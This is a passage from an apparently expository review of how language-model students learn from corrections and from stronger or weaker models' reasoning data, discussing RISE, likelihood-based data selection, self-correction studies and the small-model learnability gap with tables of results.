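| Correction | Hard problems solved | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|
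| **No training** | 0% | about 95.5% |
| **Smallest edit, by a stronger model** | 56.0% | 91.6% |
| **Largest rewrite, by a stronger model** | about 25% | 80.7% |
| **Reference solution from the dataset** | 48.9% | 74.4% |
| **Smallest edit, by the student's own copy** | 21.9% | 92.4% |

Among the stronger model's corrections, those closer to the student's attempt did better on both measures. The smallest edits lowered the text's log-probability under the student by 86, and the largest rewrites lowered it by 433. But the reference solutions, which are not based on the student's attempt, taught it to solve almost twice as many hard problems as the largest rewrites. The student's own edits caused the least forgetting but also taught it the least. Resemblance to the student's own work therefore seems to preserve its existing abilities, while learning to solve new problems also depends on what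 the correction contains.

Students also did better when they received new corrections in each round. Averaged over both students and all the tasks, they reached 37% on the hard problems, compared with about 20% for students that kept using corrections of their original attempts. The second group also lost much of its held-out performance. A student's old attempts can therefore become poor training data for it. RISE collects new attempts in each round, but the exchange between Llama2 and Mistral stopped after one round, so neither student trained on corrections of its later mistakes.

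Small edits did not always work best. On its hard MATH problems, Qwen3-8B solved 13.6% after training with a rival method that doesn't try to keep corrections small, against 3.1% after projected distillation, though the rival method caused more forgetting. Deshmukh and colleagues did not train a student on corrections of another model's attempts, so their results support keeping a correction close to the attempt but don't show whether the attempt should be the student's own.

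### Likelihood as a measure of fit

Researchers can measure how familiar a solution is to a student without training it. They run the solution through the student once and record the probability of each token. The average log-probability,

(1/n) Σₖ log p_θ(tₖ | problem, earlier tokens),

is high when the student could easily have written the n tokens itself. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected solutions to the same problems from several models and kept the most probable one under each student. On a set of programming and mathematics tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5 after training on these, compared with 38.8 after training on solutions from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest source. For Qwen2.5-7B the scores were 56.7 and 42.9.

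Training a student on its own solutions can work worse than training it on another model's, even though its own are more familiar. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model, had it write solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on those. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4 this way, compared with 36.8 on the original dataset, and Mistral-7B averaged 28.4 compared with 32.7. Outside data also did better in four similar tests on MATH, by between 1.7 and 6.7 points. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the self-generated solutions. The fresh copy may also have picked up the first copy's mistakes.

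Likelihood is also an unreliable guide when the candidate solutions come from different models. Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal is in the Steps*, first compared solutions from a single model, QwQ-32B. Training on the most familiar third of them raised a student's score from 35.3% to 38.2%, while training on the least familiar third lowered it to 32.0%. But when they compared solutions from three models, Qwen3-32B's were the most familiar to the students and produced the worst results. A 32B student scored 63.2% when trained on the most familiar of the three models' solutions to each problem, and 65.1% when trained on one picked at random.

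Just and colleagues think students reuse individual steps but seldom whole solutions. So they scored each step given only the problem and the few steps before it, which raised the 32B student's result to 72.6%. Familiarity still helped, but only when they measured it over short stretches of reasoning.

Yang and colleagues found that the best data was moderately unfamiliar. Their measure of unfamiliarity is surprisal, the negative of the log-probability. These are four of the eleven sources they tried for the student Qwen-2.5-7B:

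| Source | Average surprisal | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| **Magistral-Small** | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| **Qwen-3-8B** | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0.83 | 47.8 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 1.36 | 42.7 |

One proposed measure divides the average rank of the tokens by their average surprisal, where rank 1 is the student's most probable next token. A low ratio is best. A token with a probability of 10% that is still the student's second choice has a rank of 2 and a surprisal of 2.3, giving a ratio of about 0.9. The student would seldom write this token but ranks it above almost every alternative. A first choice with a probability of 90% has a ratio of 9.5 because its surprisal is low, which leaves the student almost nothing to learn from it. A token that ranks 500th with a probability of 0.01% has a ratio of 54. Across whole datasets, the ratio's rank correlation with the students' final scores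 averaged 0.86 in strength, where 1 would be a perfect match. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) similarly argues that choosing familiar steps throws out the source model's least obvious ideas, which are often the most valuable.

How much unfamiliarity is useful may depend on the student. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, had two large models solve 12,000 MATH problems and trained five students on either the more familiar or the less familiar solution to each. Averaging their results over ten tests gives the following advantage for the less familiar solutions, in points:

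| Student | After one pass through the data | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5B** | −8.5 | −7.8 |
| **3B** | −10.9 | −6.6 |
| **4B** | −9.1 | −2.5 |
| **7B** | −7.6 | +1.0 |
| **8B** | −4.0 | +1.5 |

Familiar data worked better for every student at first. With more training, the two largest students did slightly better on unfamiliar data, while the smallest often got stuck repeating the question or a wrong answer. The evidence for the reversal is weak because the gains are only 1 to 1.5 points and each score is the best from up to 20 checkpoints, chosen separately for every test. The students also differ in more than size, since the 7B model specializes in mathematics and the 4B and 8B models belong to a newer generation. The evidence for the small students' large losses is much stronger.

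### Testing the explanation against the exchange

Resemblance to the student can explain only one of the two results in RISE. If it were all that mattered, both models should have done better on their own data than on each other's. The weaker model, Llama2, did so by 5.5 points on the five-turn vote, but the stronger model, Mistral, did 3.5 points worse on its own data than on Llama2's.

Averaged over the two students, Llama2's data had an advantage of 4.5 points, while each student gained only about 1 point from using its own data. On first attempts, both effects were larger, at 5.7 points for Llama2's data and 2.8 for a student's own. Resemblance to the student's own data may well have helped both students, but something else about Llama2's data must have outweighed it.

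Even Llama2's result supports the DAgger argument less than it seems to. Applied to whole attempts, the argument is about how a student responds to its own failures, so the source of the data should affect revision. But Llama2 lost the most from Mistral's data, 8.5 points, on the first attempt, when it had no earlier failure to read. Its advantage from revising over voting on independent attempts was larger with Mistral's data, although that difference could be chance. Only the version of the argument about individual tokens can explain a worse first attempt.

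At least three explanations are possible. The simplest is that Llama2's file was better for any student, perhaps because of the extra GPT-3.5 material it may have contained. The idea that data works best when it resembles the student's own would then need no revision, since the poorer fit would only reduce Mistral's gain from the better file.

Another possibility is that a capable student benefits from unfamiliar data while a less capable one does not, as in Dang and colleagues' experiment. This would explain the direction of both results, with Llama2 doing better on its own attempts and Mistral doing better on another model's. But it would not mean that Llama2's weakness helped Mistral. A model as strong as Mistral should have worked just as well if its attempts were equally unfamiliar, but nobody has trained Mistral on such a model's attempts under the RISE procedure.

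The last possibility is that Llama2's attempts were more predictable for Mistral than Mistral's own. This can happen because a model that samples its tokens at random sometimes picks improbable ones. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, text that followed a student's most common pattern had an average surprisal of 1.38, compared with 1.67 for text sampled from the student itself. If a weaker model writes short, predictable solutions, they could therefore fit a stronger student better than the student's own samples do.

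The last two possibilities make opposite predictions about how probable Llama2's attempts are under Mistral. Running each file once through the untrained Mistral would be enough to compare them, but Qu and colleagues do not report that measurement.

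## Whether a weaker model's mistakes are easier to learn from

Qu and colleagues suspect they got this result mainly because Mistral's errors are "harder to comprehend for a worse base model", so that Llama2 memorised them or learned to make things up. Similarly, a weaker pupil may not be able to follow a subtle mistake in a good classmate's work, even though the good pupil can usually see where the weaker one went wrong.

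This explanation takes up only a few sentences of the paper, but it depends on four claims:

1. To learn from a correction, a student has to grasp what was wrong with the attempt before it.
2. A stronger model can grasp a weaker model's mistakes.
3. A weaker model often can't grasp a stronger model's mistakes.
4. A student that trains on corrections it can't grasp memorises them and does no better on new problems.

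If all four are true, Llama2 should do worse on Mistral's data than on its own, as it did. But they give no reason to expect Mistral to do better on Llama2's data than on its own, unless Mistral also has trouble understanding its own mistakes. In the two-by-two table's notation, D(W) should be positive and D(S) close to zero, so the interaction should be negative. In RISE, the interaction was large enough to count as evidence only on first attempts, when the student has no earlier mistake to understand.

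### An easy repair and a hard one

The RISE paper includes several examples of a trained model revising its answers. In the ping-pong problem described earlier, the model mistakenly added 4 to 4 instead of adding 25% of 4. Correcting this leaves the other steps unchanged, and the student only needs to know what "25% more" means.

In another problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases its value by 150%. The increase is 150% of $80,000, or $120,000, so the house is now worth $200,000. Josh has spent $130,000, so his profit is $70,000. The model never gave this answer in five attempts. The first four all calculated the $120,000 correctly but made one or both of two mistakes.

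| | Leaves out the repairs | Subtracts the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Treats the increase as the new value** | $40,000 (first attempt) | −$10,000 (second and fourth) |
| **Adds the increase to the old value** | $120,000 (third attempt) | $70,000 (correct) |

Fixing either mistake alone produces another wrong answer. The second attempt reaches $70,000, then subtracts the purchase price from it. To correct this, the model has to reread the problem and work out that profit means the final value minus everything Josh spent. In the fifth attempt, it applies the percentage to the wrong base, although it had done that part correctly before. It divides the $50,000 repair bill by 1.5 and treats the resulting $33,333 as the increase in value.

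How much a model rewrites is a poor guide to how deep its mistake was. In one gumball problem, a model correctly writes 4x + 22 but calculates 54 instead of 70 for x = 12, then rewrites the whole solution to fix that one arithmetic error.

These examples don't show that Mistral's mistakes were any harder to follow than Llama2's. They probably all come from Llama2, the weaker model, because they show a model after two rounds of training and the paper reports a second round only for Llama2. A weak student might learn less from a correction to the house problem than from one to the ping-pong problem, but Llama2 probably made both kinds of mistake.

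### Whether stronger models make harder mistakes

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes an "error depth hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Three models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and then tried to correct their own wrong answers. They also sorted their errors into calculation slips, faulty logic and misreadings of the problem.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
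|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| **Wrong answers** | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| **Share that were calculation slips** | 22% | 62% | 37% |
| **Corrected after one check** | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| **Corrected within three rounds** | 20% | 68% | 61% |

DeepSeek gave only 30 wrong answers, so the 95% range for its 17% runs from 6% to 35%, and the difference after one check could be chance. The difference after three rounds is too large to be chance. The error types are less reliable because a model that misread a problem may not be able to tell that it did. Each model worked only on its own mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 could have followed DeepSeek's.

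In a much larger experiment, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 without seeing the right answers. The stronger a model was, the smaller the share of its wrong answers the judges rejected. They accepted its correct answers only slightly more often than those of weaker models.

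This is good evidence that strong models' mistakes are harder to recognise. But the finding averages over the judges, so it describes a source effect, meaning that models in general spot a weak model's mistakes more easily. The comprehension argument also requires that weak judges lose more accuracy than strong judges when the mistakes come from a strong model. Zhou and colleagues found that models which solve more problems tend to be better judges, but a judge's ability made little difference on easy problems and helped on hard problems only above a certain level.

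### The difficulty of the remaining problems

A strong model's mistakes might look deeper only because they occur on harder problems. DeepSeek failed only 6% of its problems, while GPT-3.5 also failed many that DeepSeek found easy. Even if both models went wrong in the same way on any given problem, DeepSeek's mistakes would be harder to correct on average. The obvious check would be to compare the models on problems both failed, but Li does not do this. Some of DeepSeek's 30 recorded mistakes may also be errors in the answer key.

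The results from the 15 judges answer part of this objection. The rate at which they rejected wrong solutions showed no clear trend with problem difficulty, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why strong models' mistakes escape notice. However, the judges also rejected more correct solutions on hard problems, so they did become worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the problems got harder.

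How strongly the objection applies to the RISE exchange depends on which version of Llama2 wrote the attempts. The untrained version would have failed on many problems that Mistral could solve. The boosted version was about as accurate as Mistral, so the two models should have failed on similarly hard problems. But if their accuracy was that close, there is also little reason to expect Mistral's mistakes to be deeper than Llama2's, and the comprehension argument depends on that difference.

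### Whether a student has to understand the mistake

A model can correct a wrong answer by solving the problem again, without recognising that the first answer was wrong. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers but corrected only 27% after one check. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found a similar gap in three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 1.7B to 8B. When continuing partial solutions that already contained a mistake, the models reached a valid solution in 49% to 66% of attempts if they had only the problem, and in 75% to 89% if they could also read a worked solution. In a separate test, the models used the worked solution to judge whether partial solutions were correct so far, and flagged only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones. The researchers counted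 unreadable replies as failures, which lowers those figures somewhat. Even so, the models seem to have recovered mostly by following the worked solution, without diagnosing the mistake.

RISE allows the same shortcut, because its retry message repeats the problem. Some of its benefit also seems to depend little on particular mistakes. One round of training on GSM8K rollouts raised Llama2's five-turn vote score on GSM8K from 11.1 to 50.7, and one round on MATH rollouts raised it to 32.6. Training on mistakes from a different and much harder set of problems therefore produced more than half of the gain. A general habit of working step by step and trying something new when told to retry would explain this better than an understanding of specific errors.

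Failing to correct a mistake doesn't prove that a model can't understand it, either. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed 14 models the same errors in two ways. In one version the error was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the model's own unfinished reply. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to real mistakes in competition mathematics. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy when the error appears as the model's own) / (accuracy when it appears as the user's)

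A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average over the 14 models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models were often able to correct the error but didn't do so without the added word.

This blind spot may not explain why Mistral learned more from Llama2's mistakes than from its own. Tsui found that models correct errors better when the errors are presented as someone else's, but changed only where the error appeared, not who made it. In the RISE format, failed attempts appear in the model's own turn, and the next message says that they are wrong. If the exchange kept this format, Mistral saw Llama2's mistakes presented as its own, and the blind spot should have affected both files equally. Presenting errors as the user's also helps much less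 with mistakes that a model really made. When Tsui did this with errors that models had left uncorrected in their own work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

Tsui also trained a model on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections, which reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Ordinary training data contains almost no such examples. In four widely used datasets, the median reply has no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". A student might therefore benefit from corrections mainly because it learns to attempt them, and mistakes from any source could teach it that. This may not be enough on its own, though, since the models in the previous section that were trained on synthetic errors learned to announce corrections but often missed their real mistakes.

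### Training on verified corrections

Qiu and Agarwal also tested directly whether students learn to recover from mistakes by training on corrections. The conditions were about as favourable to understanding as they could be, because the mistakes were the student's own and a copy of the student wrote the corrections. They collected the data in four steps:

1. The student attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept problems with both right and wrong attempts.
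2. A stronger model marked a mistake in each wrong attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it.
3. The copy of the student read the instruction and a worked solution, and continued from the mistake.
4. The researchers kept continuations that reached the right answer and made sense without the worked solution.

The comparison was on-policy self-distillation, where the source model is a copy of the student that is given the worked solution. Three variants replaced 25%, 50% or all of the self-distillation updates with training on the verified corrections.

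The more corrections a student trained on, the better it predicted corrections on problems it had not seen. But all three variants scored lower than ordinary self-distillation when they had to continue from a mistake by themselves, at both 4B and 8B. Compared with no training, training only on corrections also lowered the average score on five mathematics competitions, by 7.25 points for the 4B student and 2.42 points for the 8B student.

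The result casts some doubt on the comprehension argument but doesn't refute it. The researchers tested recovery on only 25 problems for one student and 20 for the other, and the untrained students already solved 86% to 92% of them, which left little room to improve. The competition results are stronger evidence. Together, the results suggest that a student can learn from corrections and still not use what it learned when it solves problems itself, a possibility the comprehension argument leaves out. These students did more than memorise the corrections, because their predictions also improved on new problems.

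### What unfamiliar examples do to a student

For the claim that Llama2 would memorise what it couldn't grasp, Qu and colleagues cite Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. That work also used Llama2-7B. It asks what a model learns from a question and answer when it lacks the knowledge to connect the two. The proposed answer is that the model learns a "blind guess", the one distribution of answers that would give the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples if the model ignored the questions:

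P_unf = the P that minimises Σᵢ L(P, answer i), summed over the unfamiliar examples

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained the model on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across the four options, while the answers given for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. In another experiment, they trained the model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and it learned to do the same for new unfamiliar questions while still answering familiar ones.

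This suggests how training on corrections the student can't understand might go wrong. A student that couldn't connect Mistral's mistakes to the corrections could still learn what a correction usually looks like, with an apology, numbered steps and a different answer. Its revisions would then have little to do with its earlier attempts. But this is almost the opposite of memorising, because the student would be ignoring the details of individual examples.

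The experiments also differ from the RISE exchange because they test factual knowledge, include no failed attempts to correct, and don't compare weak and strong sources. Kang and colleagues measure familiarity by how well the untrained model answers the question. Both files in the exchange were built on the same GSM8K problems, so by that measure the problems in Mistral's file were as familiar to Llama2 as those in its own. The difference in results could therefore only have come from the attempts.

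Qu and colleagues seem to doubt the connection elsewhere in the paper. They expect RISE to encourage hallucination on questions that need missing knowledge, but write that this is "not the failure mode on reasoning problems". They note that a vote over several attempts usually beats a single attempt, so the models can often reach the right answer without new knowledge. The scores from the exchange don't look like blind guessing either. If Llama2 had learned only the general form of a correction from Mistral's file, revising should have helped it less than it did after training on its own file. But the advantage of revising over voting on independent attempts was, if anything, larger with Mistral's file.

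### More mistakes, and more basic ones

A rival explanation is that a weaker model fails more often and on more basic things, so its data contains more corrections and covers more of what any student needs to know. This doesn't depend on what either student can understand. If it is right, both students should do better on the weaker model's data, and in RISE they did, on every measure. But this explanation has the same weakness as the others: if the boosted Llama2 wrote the attempts, it probably failed about as often as Mistral.

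The best illustration is *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), in which models learn to write episodes of short online dramas by building a library of written rules while their parameters stay fixed. A model reads an outline of a professional writer's episode and writes its own script. Another model lists the differences between this script and the professional's. The first model then adds or revises rules in its library, which it can consult when it writes the next script.

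Two of the models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Each built a library of rules from the same five drama series. Opus then wrote 385 episodes from six new series with no rules, with its own rules and with Sonnet's. The researchers counted ten features of the scripts. For six of these features, either a higher or a lower count is considered better.

| Opus 4.8 | No rules | Own rules | Sonnet's rules | Professional scripts |
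|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Action lines a camera can't film, per episode (fewer is better)** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Words for violence, strong emotion and similar, per episode** | 8.8 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| **Confrontations per 1,000 words** | 2.59 | 3.17 | 3.64 | 3.47 |
| **Episodes that stop in the middle of the action** | 46% | 73% | 68% | 62% |
| **Episodes that open with a conflict** | 68% | 74% | 79% | 59% |
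| **Episodes where characters use the key props** | 56% | 60% | 73% | 57% |

Opus did better with Sonnet's rules than with its own on five of the six, and all five differences are larger than chance would explain. The exception is stopping in the middle of the action, where the difference could be chance. Li and colleagues explain the pattern by the mistakes each model made. Without rules, Sonnet used only 3.3 of the violent or emotional words per episode, so it had to learn basics that Opus already did well. Sonnet's library has about five times as many rules with a numerical limit for the same amount of text, and Sonnet revised its typical rule 19 times, compared with 4 for Opus. Advice for particular genres makes up 63% of Opus's library and 43% of Sonnet's. The explanation also fits the exception, because ending episodes was one of the things Opus did badly without rules.

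The mistakes themselves seem to matter. In another comparison, Sonnet wrote rules by reading the professional scripts directly, without first writing its own. It produced 131 sets of rules, but the share of episodes that stopped in the middle of the action stayed about the same (32%, versus 34% without rules). With 23 sets of rules drawn from the same 20 series but based on its own mistakes, the share rose to 67%.

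Here a stronger model did better with what a weaker model learned from its failures, but Opus received those lessons as text to read while writing. In RISE, the student has to extract the lesson from examples, and training changes its weights. Opus also never saw Sonnet's mistakes, because an automatic check rejected any rule that described how the model had gone wrong, leaving only instructions for what to do. The result therefore didn't depend on whether Opus could understand those mistakes.

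The evidence for the weaker model's rules is also less clear than the count of five out of six suggests. The features measure writing habits, and Opus went beyond the professional scripts on all six when it used Sonnet's rules. Judged by closeness to the professionals' episodes, the two libraries tie at three features each. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which also beat Sonnet on five of the six features without any rules, did better with Sonnet's rules on only one feature and with its own on two. The other three differences were too small to tell which rules were better.

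Sonnet never wrote with Opus's rules, so one of the four combinations of model and rules is untested. If Sonnet would also have done worse with Opus's rules than with its own, Sonnet's library may just be better for both models.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A new exchange could test these explanations against one another. Like the better-controlled version described earlier, it would use only problems that both models failed, with one failed attempt from each model per problem. The same correct solution would follow each attempt at a problem, so the two files would differ only in the mistakes.

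Before training, each student would try to find the first wrong step in every attempt. It would also solve the problems with and without seeing the attempt, to separate understanding a mistake from solving the problem independently. People who didn't know which model had written an attempt would sort the mistakes into slips, like the one in the ping-pong problem, and misreadings, like those in the house problem. Both students would then train on equally large sets of each kind of mistake from each model.

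| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| **The weaker model makes more mistakes, or the stronger model's are on harder problems** | The source no longer matters to either student |
| **The weaker model's mistakes are more basic** | Both students learn more from slips, whichever model made them |
| **The weaker student can't grasp the stronger model's mistakes** | Only the weaker student learns less from misreadings, especially those it couldn't locate before training |
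| **Data works best when it resembles the student's own** | Each student learns more from its own attempts, even with the same kind of mistake |

One more file would pair each correct solution with a failed attempt at a different problem. If students learned just as much from that file, the content of the mistakes would not matter, and all the explanations based on that content would be wrong.

The experiment would need more data than the original exchange, which could distinguish an interaction from chance only if it exceeded 5 points. Halving that threshold would take four times as many test problems, and the researchers would also have to repeat every training run.

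## When a stronger model's reasoning fails to help a weaker one

The students in the exchange between Llama2 and Mistral trained on failed attempts and their corrections. Most reasoning data consists of complete, correct solutions, and many more experiments have tested whether a weaker student can learn from a stronger model's solutions. By 2019, researchers working on image classifiers had found a "capacity gap", in which a small network sometimes learned less from a very large network than from a medium-sized one. Researchers returned to the question in 2025, after reasoning models began to write solutions thousands of tokens long, with many false starts, revisions and checks.

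### The small-model learnability gap

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten student models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to MATH problems. They compared training on long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, with training on short ones from Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared training on solutions from two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-3B, so "stronger" in that comparison means larger. Each comparison used only problems that both sources had solved. The table shows the differences in average score, in points, over five mathematics tests.

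| Student | Long minus short solutions | Large minus small source |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-0.5B** | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | +3.8 | +4.3 |

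All five students with up to 3B parameters did worse when trained on long solutions than on short ones, while all five larger students did better. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The evidence is strongest for the 1.5B student, which lost 10.7 points on MATH and 7.9 on GSM8K.

The size of the source mattered less, and both 3B students were exceptions, doing slightly better with the large source. Two of the five tests are also very small, so a single problem changes a student's average by 0.5 points on the 40-problem AMC and by 0.7 on the 30-problem AIME. Five AMC problems account for 2.5 of the 3.5 points that the smallest student lost. But the pattern mostly held when Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more pairs of sources, from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Students of up to 1.5B did worse with the larger source in eight of nine cases,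 usually by less than 2 points, while students of 7B or more did better with it in all fifteen.

Some of these results, like RISE's, compare a stronger model's data with the student's own. Qwen2.5-3B was both a student and the small source, so its 0.3-point difference means it learned about as much from the 72B model's solutions as from its own. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.3 points higher after training on a 70B model's solutions than after training on its own. The 70B student, which was the same model as the 70B source or a later version of it, scored 6.7 points higher with that source's solutions than with the 8B model's. With complete solutions, then, the 8B and 70B students both did better on the stronger model's data, whereas both students in RISE did better on the weaker model's.

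Li and colleagues don't report how the students scored before training, so their results can't show whether a strong model's solutions are worse than no training, only that they are worse than an easier source. The closest thing to a baseline is Qwen2.5-3B's score of 39.4 after training on its own solutions. The same model scored 40.3 after training on long solutions and 43.4 after training on short ones, so the long solutions don't seem to have harmed it.

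A student's knowledge of the subject also affected the gap for long solutions, which was much smaller for a 1.5B model that specialises in mathematics than for the general model of the same size. The gap was usually larger for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

### Mixing easy and hard solutions

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called Mix Distillation, in which one fifth of the training solutions are long and the rest are short, or one fifth come from the large source and the rest from the small one.

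| Training data | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| **Long solutions** | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| **Short solutions** | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| **One fifth long, the rest short** | 45.9 | 35.1 |
| **Large source** | 39.7 | 32.8 |
| **Small source** | 39.4 | 31.2 |
| **One fifth large source, the rest small** | 45.8 | 34.7 |

Both students scored higher after training on either mixture than after training on any unmixed dataset. Qwen2.5-3B's gain is probably overstated, because the researchers tried several proportions with this student and found that one fifth gave the highest average on the same five tests. The Llama student's gain of about 2 points is a fairer estimate.

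After training on the first mixture, Qwen2.5-3B wrote solutions that averaged 1,249 tokens, compared with 3,385 after training only on long solutions and 576 after training only on short ones. If it had written a long solution a fifth of the time and a short one otherwise, the average would have been about 1,140, so it may have learned two separate ways of answering. In one printed example, though, it combined them by pausing to consider an alternative within a short solution.

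### The same long solutions for students of four sizes

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, do report scores from before training, and their results for a 1.7B student are among the most recent detailed ones for a model under 3B. They had Qwen3-32B write long solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems, kept only the correct ones, and trained four Qwen3 base models on them for eight passes. Each solution has a long thinking part followed by a tidy write-up. For comparison, they also trained each student on the write-ups alone.

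| Student | MATH: before | MATH: write-ups | MATH: full solutions | AIME: before | AIME: write-ups | AIME: full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.7B** | 58.9 | 59.5 | 56.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| **4B** | 70.8 | 74.3 | 86.2 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 30.7 |
| **8B** | 76.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 47.7 |
| **14B** | 77.8 | 82.4 | 95.1 | 14.7 | 17.0 | 66.0 |

The thinking part produced most of the improvement in the three larger students and none in the smallest. The 1.7B student's loss of 2.7 points on MATH is small enough to be chance, since it had scored 59.1 two passes earlier. Training on the long solutions therefore made little difference to its performance in mathematics.

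Its results on other subjects were mixed. Ren and colleagues describe its gains as marginal or negative on every test, but they also report a rise from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The write-ups alone raised it to 35.6%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 14.3% to 9.4%. Random guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, and a model that scores less than half of that is often failing to give a usable answer.

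The 1.7B student's response lengths also suggest that it learned to write long reasoning but often not how to finish it. On MATH, its average response grew from 1,700 tokens to 16,800, while the trained 14B student averaged 5,300. On GPQA-Diamond, the 1.7B student averaged 28,200 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768. In one printed example, it finds the right candidates early, then repeats "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reaches the token limit.

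The stronger students seem to have learned more general habits. When Ren and colleagues trained the 14B student on long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, its MATH score rose from 77.8 to 91.5. The game involves almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, but its solutions are full of trial, error and checking. After the same training, the 1.7B student scored 57.1 on MATH, slightly below its starting score.

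The researchers also compared the probabilities that the trained 14B and 1.7B students gave to the tokens of eleven long solutions. The 14B student's advantage was greatest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. This suggests that the 1.7B student had more trouble choosing when to reconsider than doing the calculations. The researchers don't report the same comparison for the untrained models, so some of the difference may have existed before training.

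Training also made the 14B student comply with more harmful requests: it complied fully with 20.0% before training, 23.3% after training on the write-ups and 53.7% after training on the full solutions.

### How training length and the choice of student change the result

All four students got worse before they improved. The 8B student's MATH score fell from 76.8 to 44.4 after a quarter of the first pass, passed its starting level by the middle of that pass, and reached about 90 after four passes. An experimenter who stopped after the first quarter of a pass would have concluded that long solutions harm every student. Repetition also helped the 14B student, which scored 61.7 on AIME after eight passes over 2,500 solutions but 48.0 after one pass over 20,000, with the same number of updates.

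Li and colleagues trained for only two passes, so part of their gap may come from stopping too early. But stopping early can't fully explain the gap for the smallest students. The 1.7B student fell to 42.9 on MATH, recovered to about its starting score and made no clear progress over the last four passes. Dang and colleagues saw a similar pattern. After five passes, their largest students had begun to benefit slightly from unfamiliar solutions, but their smallest had not.

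It is harder to say what makes a student capable enough, because neither its accuracy before training nor its size is a reliable guide. InternLM2.5-20B, an older base model, started at 53.7 on MATH, below the 1.7B student's 58.9, but reached 80.3 after training on the same long solutions. The 4B student still finished above it. InternLM also gained less than a point on MATH from the Countdown data, which the researchers attribute to its weaker mathematical knowledge.

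Whether training on long solutions is worse than no training depends on how the student behaves before training. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 3.9% of the MATH problems before training and 38.0% afterwards. Much of this improvement may have come from learning to give an answer and stop, since the untrained model wrote an average of 29,200 tokens per problem.

### Distillation from DeepSeek-R1

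The best-known example of training on a stronger model's reasoning is DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used its long solutions to train a range of smaller models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training taught a 7B student anything new or only made it more reliable at what it could already do. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that has only become more reliable will beat its original version at k = 1, but the original should catch up when both have hundreds of attempts.

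Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but fewer when k was large. The student trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation gave the student new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to find solutions their base models could already reach.

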